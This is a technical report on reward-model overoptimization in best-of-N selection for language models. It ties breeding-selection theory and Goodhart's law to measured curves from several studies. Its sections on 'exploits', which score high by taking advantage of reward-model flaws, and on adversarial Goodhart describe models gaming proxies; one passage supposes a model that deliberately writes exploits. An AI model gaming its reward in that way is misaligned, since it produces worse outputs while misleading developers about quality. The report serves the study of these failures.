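Developers rarely report r. They usually report *pairwise accuracy*, the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the better output the higher score. If scores and targets are jointly normal, one figure determines the other, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows:

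accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 67% means an r of 0.5. An accuracy of 60% means 0.31, and 90% means 0.95. At exactly 75%, r is 0.71, the value at which the target's share of the proxy's rise reaches one half. If the error is unrelated to the target, then, a reward model with an accuracy below 75% mostly selects for error, even when its choices improve the target. (This last step is original here.)

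The conversion requires both outputs in a pair to come from the same model and the same prompt. Outputs from different models often differ more in quality, so test pairs that mix models are easier to rank and make the accuracy too high.

Errors in the human labels have the opposite effect. A developer who took the labels as the truth would underestimate r. Suppose the reward model and each person's judgment both have a correlation of 0.7 with real quality, and their errors are unrelated. The reward model's correlation with one person's judgment is then only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and its measured accuracy is 66%.

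The results of best-of-N itself provide another way to estimate r. Under joint normality, the 68% preference for best-of-64 answers in the WebGPT study implies a correlation of about 0.28 between the reward model's score and one person's judgment. The correlation with real quality was probably higher, because the 0.28 also reflects people's own inconsistency. (Both of these calculations are original here.)

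Without joint normality, a reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still select terrible answers. If it orders 99 of 100 answers perfectly but ranks the worst one first, it gets 98% of pairs right, yet best-of-100 returns the worst answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a small error in pairwise comparisons doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true reward.

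A perfectly accurate reward model guarantees the best possible selection in best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this and shows that in reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. Converting accuracy into r can therefore help predict the results of best-of-N, but not those of reinforcement learning.

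### When selecting on a proxy beats measuring the target

Breeders often select on one trait to improve another. *Genetic Correlation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New England, gives reasons for this. The trait they want to improve may be expensive to measure, like feed intake, or measurable only late in life. It may also have heritability so low that measuring it reveals little about an animal's genes.

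Indirect selection can work better than selecting on the desired trait itself. The ratio of the correlated response to the response to direct selection is (i_x · r_A · h_x)/(i_y · h_y). At equal intensity, indirect selection produces the larger response if r_A · h_x is greater than h_y.

The slides compare selecting on weight with selecting on length as ways to breed heavier salmon. If weight has a heritability of 0.09, length has a heritability of 0.16, and their genetic correlation is 0.95, then selecting on length produces 27% more weight gain than selecting on weight. If the heritability of weight is 0.39 instead, selecting on length produces 39% less. With the original heritabilities but a genetic correlation of 0.15, it produces 80% less.

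Pig breeding gives a less clear-cut example. In *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, Hegedűs, Leite and colleagues (2025) analyzed injuries to 33,329 pigs, presumably mostly bites from other pigs. Technicians scored each pig's tail and ears from 0 to 3. Selecting the best 5% on tail scores would reduce tail damage by a predicted 0.535 genetic standard deviations per generation, while selecting on the sum of the tail and ear scores would reduce it by 0.610. The sum did better despite a genetic correlation of 0.80 with tail damage, because its breeding values were more accurate and allowed a higher selection intensity. For ear damage, the predicted reduction was larger when selecting on the ear score (0.783) than on the sum (0.681).

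With language models, the closest thing to direct selection is having a person rate every candidate. One person's rating is a noisy measurement of quality, so h_y is the correlation between the rating and the target. For the reward model, r_A · h_x is r, so the reward model selects better than the person if r is higher than h_y. This can happen even if the reward model learned from ratings of the same kind, because training on thousands of them averages out much of the chance error. Training doesn't remove biases that the raters share.

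Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy raters whose choices differed from the noise-free ones in 33.6% of pairs. By the conversion above, such a rater's judgments correlate at about 0.49 with the target. A reward model with an r of 0.6 would select better than that rater from the same number of candidates. Even one with an r of 0.4 could do better if it scored more candidates. Selecting its best of 16 would raise the target by 0.71 standard deviations, while selecting the rater's best of 4 would raise it by 0.50.

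Real people may be much more reliable than these simulated ones. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally large, each person's judgment had a correlation of about 0.87 with what they were all trying to judge. That is likely too high for best-of-N, because some of the pairs of summaries came from different sources and were probably easier to tell apart than two outputs from one model. If 0.87 were right, a reward model would need a pairwise accuracy of about 83% against the true target to select better than one such person from the same candidates.

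## When can more selection lower the target?

If proxy and target are jointly normal, the average target can't rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. But accuracy on school-level math problems rose and then fell in Yu, Wu and Block's experiment, so the normal assumption must sometimes be wrong. Its riskiest part is that each extra point of proxy changes the target by the same amount on average, even among the highest scores.

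Breeders rely on a similar linear relationship, the breeder's equation, in which the ratio of response to selection differential is h² however hard the breeder selects. *Response to Selection for continuous traits* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) shows that this ratio stays constant under every form of selection only if breeding values and environmental effects have closely matched distributions, and that the constant is h² only if both are normal. Nobody can observe breeding values directly, and a measured trait can look normally distributed even when its breeding values are not.

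Houchmandzadeh simulated a million animals whose breeding values fell into two clusters, as they might after a farmer mixed two breeds. The ratio of response to selection differential changed with the selection cutoff. Selection also moves breeding values away from a normal distribution, even if they started with one.

A model's answers to one prompt can also be a mixture, such as of right and wrong answers, so predicting what happens at large N requires a rule that doesn't assume normality.

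### An exact rule for best-of-N

Such a rule follows from the *Robertson-Price identity*, Robertson's result that selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Frank derives it as follows. If a type makes up a fraction q of the population and has fitness w, it makes up q·w/w̄ of the population after selection, where w̄ is the average fitness. Multiplying each type's change in frequency by its trait value z and summing over types gives the change in the trait's average, Cov(w, z)/w̄.

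Frank explains that the covariance identity holds for any distribution and any relationship between fitness and trait, including nonlinear ones.

In best-of-N, an output's fitness is its chance of being selected. An output at quantile u of the proxy score scores higher than a fraction u of outputs to the same prompt. It is selected if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). The average chance of selection is 1/N, because one of the N outputs must be selected. Relative fitness is the output's own chance divided by this average, or N·u^(N−1).

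The identity then gives the rise in the target, where T is an output's target value and V(N) is the average target value of the winner:

V(N) − V(1) = Cov(N·u^(N−1), T)

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Relative fitness averages 1, so the second part is just V(1), which cancels. What remains is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Here Q(u) is the *rank curve*, the average target value of outputs whose proxy score lies at quantile u. The transmission part of Price's equation is zero here, because the user receives the winner unchanged.

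*Whether or Where?* bases its analysis on the same integral, which it calls standard and derives directly from the probability of winning. The derivation through the Robertson-Price identity is original to this report.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the weight selection gives each output. With N = 2, it rises steadily from 0 for the lowest-scoring output to 2 for the highest. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time and almost never from the bottom half. A reward model's behavior on that top 1% can therefore determine the result, although it hardly affects an average over all outputs.

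If the proxy and target are jointly normal, Q(u) is r · σ_T times the standard normal quantile at u, and the integral equals r · σ_T · i(N), as before. The straight-line prediction is therefore a special case of the exact rule.

### Where the rank curve turns

One more draw changes the result only if the new output outscores the current winner. For any quantile u, the probability that the current winner lies below u and the new output lies above it is u^N(1 − u). *Whether or Where?* shows that the average effect of the extra draw is the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by this probability.

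These weights are never negative, so an extra draw can lower the average target only if Q falls somewhere. *Whether or Where?* also proves that V(N) can't have more turns than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and falls from there on, so does V(N). Then, once an extra draw fails to help, no later draw will help either.

The result also applies to an average over prompts, but the averaged rank curve can be more complicated. If Q peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average may change direction several times.

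The position of the turn determines the N at which a developer would notice it. The weight u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is the 90th percentile for N = 9 and the 99th for N = 99. If two reward models have identical rank curves except among the top 0.1% of scores, their average results can differ by at most 1.6% of the target's full range at N = 16, but by as much as 63% at N = 1,000.

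Suppose a developer has K outputs per prompt and knows the proxy score and target value of each. The developer can calculate V(N) for every N up to K by averaging over all the ways to draw N of the K outputs. But these outputs don't determine V(N) for any larger N. For every rank curve, *Whether or Where?* constructs another whose V(N) is arbitrarily close to the original's up to K, but for which best-of-N eventually does no better than a random draw. A target that is still rising at N = 256 may therefore peak at N = 300.

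### A few exploits at the top

In this example, which is original to this report, a model sometimes writes *exploits*, outputs that get a high score by taking advantage of a flaw in the reward model. One output in a hundred is an exploit. Every exploit scores higher than every ordinary output and has a target value of −1. Among the ordinary outputs, target values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with the proxy is 0.5.

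If the N outputs include even one exploit, an exploit wins. The chance that they include none is 0.99^N, and the winner is then worth 0.5 · i(N) on average. So

V(N) = 0.99^N · 0.5 · i(N) − (1 − 0.99^N)

| N | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average target | Average target without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 13 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.48 | 1.03 |
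| 64 | 47% | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.18 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 87% | −0.68 | 1.37 |

As N increases, the proxy score keeps rising, but the target peaks at N = 13 and falls below its value for a random draw just after N = 80.

The average target peaks long before most selected outputs are exploits. If the first 13 draws contain no exploit, a fourteenth ordinary draw would raise the winner's average target by only 0.018, because selection intensity grows slowly by then. But the fourteenth output also has a 1% chance of being an exploit, which would replace an answer worth 0.83 with one worth −1. The expected loss is also about 0.018, slightly larger than the expected gain.

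Pairwise accuracy would barely register the problem. The exploits lower it only from 66.7% to 65.7%, because only about 2% of pairs include one.

Making exploits rarer helps a lot, but the target still peaks and then falls. If exploits made up 0.1% of outputs, the target would peak at about N = 80, with a value of 1.04, and would fall below the value of a random draw at about N = 960.

### When the error is unrelated to the target

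Exploits have a huge positive error and a low target value. Alternatively, the proxy could equal the target plus an error unrelated to the target.

Best-of-N can then never do worse, on average, than a random draw. With unrelated error, a higher target value always improves an output's chance of winning, so the covariance in the Robertson-Price identity can't be negative. The same argument applies to Houchmandzadeh's simulated animals. Selection for heavier ones could become more or less effective as the cutoff changed, but it could not make the next generation lighter. (This use of the identity is original here.)

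The target can still rise and then fall back toward its starting average. Whether it does depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, while in a heavy-tailed one their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, modeled selection as keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold without limit. They assumed that the error is independent of the target, and proved two contrasting results:

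- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and the target has no upper limit, the average target also rises without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target returns to that of an unselected output.

When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually only one of them is extreme. So if the error has a heavier tail than the target, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error and an ordinary target value. If the error is normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a high score more likely comes from a fairly large error and a good target value.

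Kwa and colleagues call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart", which may suggest something worse than they proved. The selected outputs end up as good as unselected ones, so the selection achieves nothing and any earlier gain in the target is lost. The harmful case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also depends on heavy-tailed error.

Heavy-tailed error also weakens the penalty on KL divergence that developers often use in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves almost like the original but very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Best-of-N can't do this, because it takes the top score on every prompt and its KL depends on N. But Mroueh's limit on the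 proxy gain at a given KL assumes normal rewards, so it doesn't apply to a heavy-tailed proxy.

### Three kinds of error for a bounded target

Many targets have a maximum. An answer to a math problem can't be better than correct. For such targets, *Whether or Where?* works out the limit of the average target under best-of-N as N grows, again with error unrelated to the target. With normal error, the average keeps rising toward the maximum. With Laplace error, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra point, it rises to a plateau between the starting average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the starting average.

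Suppose half of the answers are correct, and that without error a correct answer would score 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer that scores 10 is then either a correct answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. The probability that it is correct depends on how much more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10. The table applies the formula in *Whether or Where?* to errors with a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but produces extreme values far more often.

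| Score | Correct, normal error | Correct, Laplace error | Correct, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, an error of 9 is more than 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is correct. With Laplace error, the smaller error is always 2.7 times as likely, so a higher score adds no further evidence. With heavy-tailed error, an error of 99 is almost exactly as likely as an error of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

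In this right-or-wrong case, *Whether or Where?* calculates that best-of-N does best at N = 5, 11 and about 23 when the error follows a t distribution with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, respectively. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moves these peaks but shrinks the gains.

The target never falls with N, whatever its own distribution, if the logarithm of the error's probability density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any error that doesn't, there is some right-or-wrong target whose rank curve falls somewhere. Mixing in even a small proportion of heavy-tailed error eventually brings the target back to its starting average, and a smaller proportion only delays this.

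*Whether or Where?* tested these predictions in simulation. The main simulations used a target spread evenly over a bounded range, with a standard deviation of 1, and six proxy-target correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination of error type and correlation, the researchers drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

With normal or Laplace error, the target never clearly fell. With t-distributed error of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it peaked and then fell at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512. The theory predicts an eventual return to the starting average, but so slow that the decline begins only beyond 512. Tests on limited pools can therefore miss a later decline.

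A better proxy delayed the fall in the target and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. For error with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between proxy and target from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the target's peak from N = 12 to N = 32. By N = 512, the target had fallen 0.50 standard deviations from its peak at the lower correlation and 0.30 at the higher one. In breeding terms, a high correlation across the whole population doesn't guarantee a useful response from selecting the most extreme parents.

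These simulations show that the limits can matter at values of N that developers use, but they don't show which kind of error real reward models make. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In the most realistic test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too. It is weaker evidence about selection at very large N, because a sample of 16,000 responses could easily contain no examples of a type of error that occurs once in 100,000.

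If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the target, more selection shouldn't lower the target, but Gao and colleagues had found that more selection did lower it. OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the errors were related to the target.

### When bad outputs have the largest errors

Reward-model errors may well be larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Correct solutions to a problem often look alike, while wrong ones can contain many kinds of mistakes, and a reward model may have been trained on few examples of each kind. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, bad outputs can get most of the top scores because their errors vary more.

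In a made-up case, half of the answers are correct. The scores of correct answers are normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 is correct with probability 69%. At a score of 3 the probability is 45%, at 4 it is 14%, and at 5 it is under 2%. Choosing the better-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%, but best-of-100 lowers it to about 11%. (These calculations are original here.)

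*Whether or Where?* proves in general that if errors are normal but their spread depends on the target value, best-of-N converges on the target value with the largest spread. Differences in spread eventually outweigh any difference in average score, because at a high enough score the wider distribution always has far more outputs. If the worst outputs have the largest spread, best-of-N ends up choosing them. This is much worse than the effect of heavy-tailed error unrelated to the target, which only returns the target to its starting average.

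In a second set of simulations, the spread of the error either grew or shrank steadily as the target value rose. When the best outputs had the largest errors, the target was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. When the worst outputs had the largest errors, the target peaked and then fell for four of the six. The peak came at N = 4 for a correlation of 0.5, N = 6 for 0.6, N = 12 for 0.7 and N = 32 for 0.8.

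At a correlation of 0.5, the target fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak, ending below a random draw. At 0.8, best-of-N failed even though the proxy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. At the two highest correlations, the target did not decline within the 512 candidates.

Error that grows with distance from the average isn't enough to make the target fall. In another test, the error was proportional to the size of the target value, so the very best and very worst outputs had equally large errors. The target did not fall, because with equal spreads, selection favored the best outputs, which had higher average scores.

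Kwa and colleagues give a milder example of error related to the target. The target is normal, and the error averages zero at every target value, but only outputs within one standard deviation of the average target have any error. The highest scores then come from these outputs, so the target approaches a limit as selection gets stronger. The paper gives this limit as 0, the average of an unselected output. By the reasoning above, it should be 1, because among outputs with the same spread of normal error, an extreme score still favors those with the highest target values. This correction is original to this report. The example still shows that a proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and yet stop improving the target.

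Fitting a straight line to ordinary outputs would miss all of these failures. *Whether or Where?* tested real reward models and found that harmful top scores were rare.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, named several ways a proxy can fail under selection. In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on it also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

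In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal observed in ordinary cases no longer holds. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* divides this into two forms, "model insufficiency" and "change in regime". In model insufficiency, a simple description of the relationship works for ordinary cases but was never accurate at the extremes. In a change in regime, the relationship itself changes at the extremes.

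The normal model from the previous section is the mildest form of regressional Goodhart, since more selection never lowers the target. The exploit example is extremal Goodhart, because score and target are positively related in 99% of outputs but the relationship reverses in the rest.

Regressional Goodhart can do harm when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. The failure is still regressional, because the error is unrelated to the target and follows the same distribution for every output, but the target rises and then falls as selection increases. Whether more selection does harm depends on the shape of the rank curve, which can differ between two proxies in the same category, whether regressional or extremal.

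*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from the proxy. In best-of-N, this would mean replacing each score with the expected target value of outputs that receive it. If the rank curve only rises, the new scores have the same order as the old ones. The developer gets a more honest forecast, but best-of-N makes the same choices. If the rank curve turns down, the correction does change the choices, since it moves the exploits below good ordinary outputs. To make it, however, the developer has to know the target values of outputs at the very top of the scores, where there are few examples to learn from. (This application is original here.)

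That scarcity is part of why *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. The relationship between proxy and target can change sharply as selection gets stronger, with little warning from weaker selection. In best-of-N, at least, the selected outputs move away from the model's typical outputs at a known rate as N grows, and the original model could have written every winner in a single attempt.

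Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal, but the proxy's features don't produce the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favors length because informative answers tend to be long. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

In the adversarial form, the model deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In the exploit example, a model that tried to write exploits would raise their share above 1%. If that share reached 10%, the target would peak at N = 2, barely above zero, and best-of-6 would already do worse than a random draw.

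## What do measured best-of-N curves show?

If the proxy-target correlation stays fixed, a plot of the target against √KL should be nearly straight. If the rank curve turns down near the top, the target can level off or fall. Measured curves usually rise at first, as expected if the correlation is fixed, and then flatten. Fewer curves fall, some of them from the second draw onward.

### Up to 60,000 answers per prompt

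Gao and colleagues used small models by today's standards, but they reached a larger N than the later studies described below. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to select among outputs from a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

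They write d for √KL and describe the average gold score, measured from the level of an unselected output, as

R = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α is the curve's initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends downward. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then drew as many as 60,000 outputs per prompt, and the formula predicted the new results well.

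Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent less. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly with data than with size. Trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked outputs little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't help.

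The size of the model that generated the outputs mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the smaller one because its outputs were already better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

If β were zero, the formula would be the straight line that joint normality predicts. Gao and colleagues prove that independent normal noise can't make a normally distributed gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, they conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when selection moves outputs away from the reward model's training data.

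The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are much more erratic. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

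The gold model therefore preferred "pothole" to "sponge", the riddle's usual answer. A gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, because their curves leave out any overoptimization caused by the difference between gold scores and what people want.

### Reading the slope as a correlation

Under joint normality, the target gain is about 1.3 · r · σ_T · d. Dividing a curve's slope by 1.3 therefore gives r · σ_T, which equals the proxy-target correlation if the target's standard deviation within a prompt is 1. The slope of Gao and colleagues' formula is α − 2βd, so this figure shrinks as N grows. It can be read as the correlation still working at the margin, meaning the correlation that would explain the gain from a little more selection. (This reading is original here, as are the calculations that follow from it.)

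Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without tabulating them, so the example below uses made-up values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1.

| d | N | Target gain | Gain if the starting slope had lasted | Correlation at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | about 147 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0 |

Selecting the best of 147 answers achieves most of the eventual gain in the target, but by then the correlation at the margin has fallen to a third of its starting value. Going from 147 to 22,000 answers would add only another 0.10 to the target, whereas a developer who measured r on ordinary outputs and assumed that it stayed at 0.46 would expect another 0.60.

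The peak is very sensitive to β. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the largest possible gain, from 0.90 to 0.45, and moves the peak from N = 22,000 to N = 25.

The marginal reading doesn't depend on Gao and colleagues' formula. Suppose we replace each proxy score with the standard normal value of the same rank. The gain in the target from one more draw, divided by the increase in selection intensity, is then a weighted average of the slope of the target against these converted scores. This follows from the previous section's rule for an extra draw and holds for any distribution. The weight is largest at quantile N/(N + 1). The marginal figure at N = 147 therefore depends mostly on the top 1% or so of outputs, while a correlation measured over all outputs depends mostly on the rest.

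The figure depends on how the researchers scaled the gold scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled theirs to a variance of 1. If that variance included differences between prompts, the standard deviation within a prompt, σ_T, was below 1, and dividing α by 1.3 understates r. With half of the variance within prompts, σ_T would be 0.71, and the example's starting correlation would be 0.65 instead of 0.46. With only 19% within prompts, as in Landesberg's reference scores, the correlation would be 1.06, which is impossible. Values of α from different studies are therefore comparable only if the gold scores were scaled the same way.

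The slope can also shrink without the proxy getting worse, because the model may have few answers much better than its good ones. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed toward low scores. With such a short upper tail, even a perfect selector would gain less at large N than the normal formula predicts.

The limit is much closer when the target is correctness. If half of a model's answers are right, a perfect selector finds a right one 94% of the time among four answers and 99.6% among eight, so its curve is almost flat beyond that. A flat curve can therefore mean that the proxy has stopped working or that little is left to gain, and only a falling curve shows that the proxy ranks worse outputs above better ones.

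### How the peak grows with training data

Aouad and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with larger models to study how the amount of training data limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For training, they used 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that the answers it picked reached at any N.

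Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain, in which M is the number of comparisons:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so a selector can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. The limit therefore resembles the selection intensity for the best of about 2pM candidates, and drawing more answers than that can't raise it.

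This is why their theory predicts growth with √(log M). Aouad and colleagues compared that form with three others, each with two adjustable coefficients, by how much of the variation between ten reward models each explained:

| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, noise-free | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
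| 1.7 billion, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, though log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. A statistical test favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels but showed no clear difference for the smallest.

The two logarithmic forms, √(log M) and log M, are hard to tell apart because they are nearly the same curve over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. With a further thousandfold increase in data, the gain would grow by another 85% of that rise under √(log M) and 111% under log M, which is still only a moderate difference. (These calculations are original to this report.) For a developer deciding whether to buy more comparisons, the slow growth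 that both forms predict matters much more than the difference between them.

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider variety of prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

Aouad and colleagues found a smooth rise from as few as 600 comparisons, with no sign of the threshold near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported. The fits in the table cover only the height of each peak, not how far the target falls beyond it.

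### When selection makes answers worse

The gold scores in both of these studies came from another reward model. *Whether or Where?* instead used tasks with checkable answers, so its target was correctness. It took its data from PPE, a public benchmark with 32 answers to each prompt. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming), which gave 65 combinations of model and task.

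For each combination, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were at least as accurate as the average in 59 of the 65 combinations and less accurate in the other six, all of which involved Python programming. The table gives the loss in accuracy between the best N and N = 32, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Best N | Loss by N = 32 |
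|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and the rise was tiny. Nemotron, Starling and the two InternLM2 reward models ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, so their scores were negatively correlated with program correctness. When the correlation is negative, the normal formula predicts a loss from the second draw onward. A negative correlation is therefore enough to explain most of the failures in this benchmark, without heavy tails or a rank curve that turns near the top.

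Kwa and colleagues found that the Starling-7B reward model's scores on ordinary chat responses looked roughly normal, which they took as a sign of light-tailed error. Light tails would not have helped a developer who used the model to choose programs, because it usually gave the wrong program the higher score.

The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama 3 8B wrote them, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, and accuracy under selection fell only 1.1 points after its peak. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and the fall was 17.8 points. The other five reward models also helped with programs from some models and hurt with programs from others.

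The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, and 13 points less likely to include examples or tests. This pattern fits a persistent bias toward code that looks finished, but it doesn't prove that the reward models were responding to these features.

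As a check, the researchers also tried scoring answers by length alone. The four answers this rule ranked highest were less accurate than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect a bad proxy outside programming. But with only 32 answers per prompt, it can't detect a failure that first appears at N = 100 or N = 1,000.

### The same answers in a different format

*Whether or Where?* also includes an experiment with larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K. Four reward models each scored the same answers twice, once with the question and once without it.

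With the question included, seven of the eight curves peaked before N = 256, but their later losses were between 0.1 and 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. On these problems, drawing too many answers would have wasted computation without noticeably reducing accuracy.

The one clear failure was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at N = 4, then fell by 6.0 points (± about 2.8) by N = 256. The answers it ranked in the top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average, compared with 5.4 points more accurate when it was also given the question.

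The researchers' controls don't support the obvious explanation that nobody can judge an answer without knowing the question. The later loss was 0.8 points when they replaced every question with "[Question omitted]" and 1.0 points when they paired each answer with the wrong question. Neither loss was distinguishable from zero.

In both controls, the answer still appeared as an assistant's reply to a user, while in the failing case it appeared as the user's own message. Tulu-3 received the same information about each answer in the failing case as it did with the question omitted, but the rank curve turned down only in the failing case. The unusual format is therefore probably part of the cause.

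The answers the reward model favored in the failing case were also shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and marked a final answer less often. So this failure was not another case of a reward model favoring length.

### Other curves from 2025 and 2026

The largest collection of curves comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a math or programming problem with a model that attempted it. Some average curves kept rising, others leveled off, and others fell.

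The scores of right and wrong answers suggest why. Right answers usually had the higher average score, but in most settings the scores of wrong answers varied more. As N grows, the spread matters more than the average, which is the uneven error described in the previous section. If both sets of scores are normal, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

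N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

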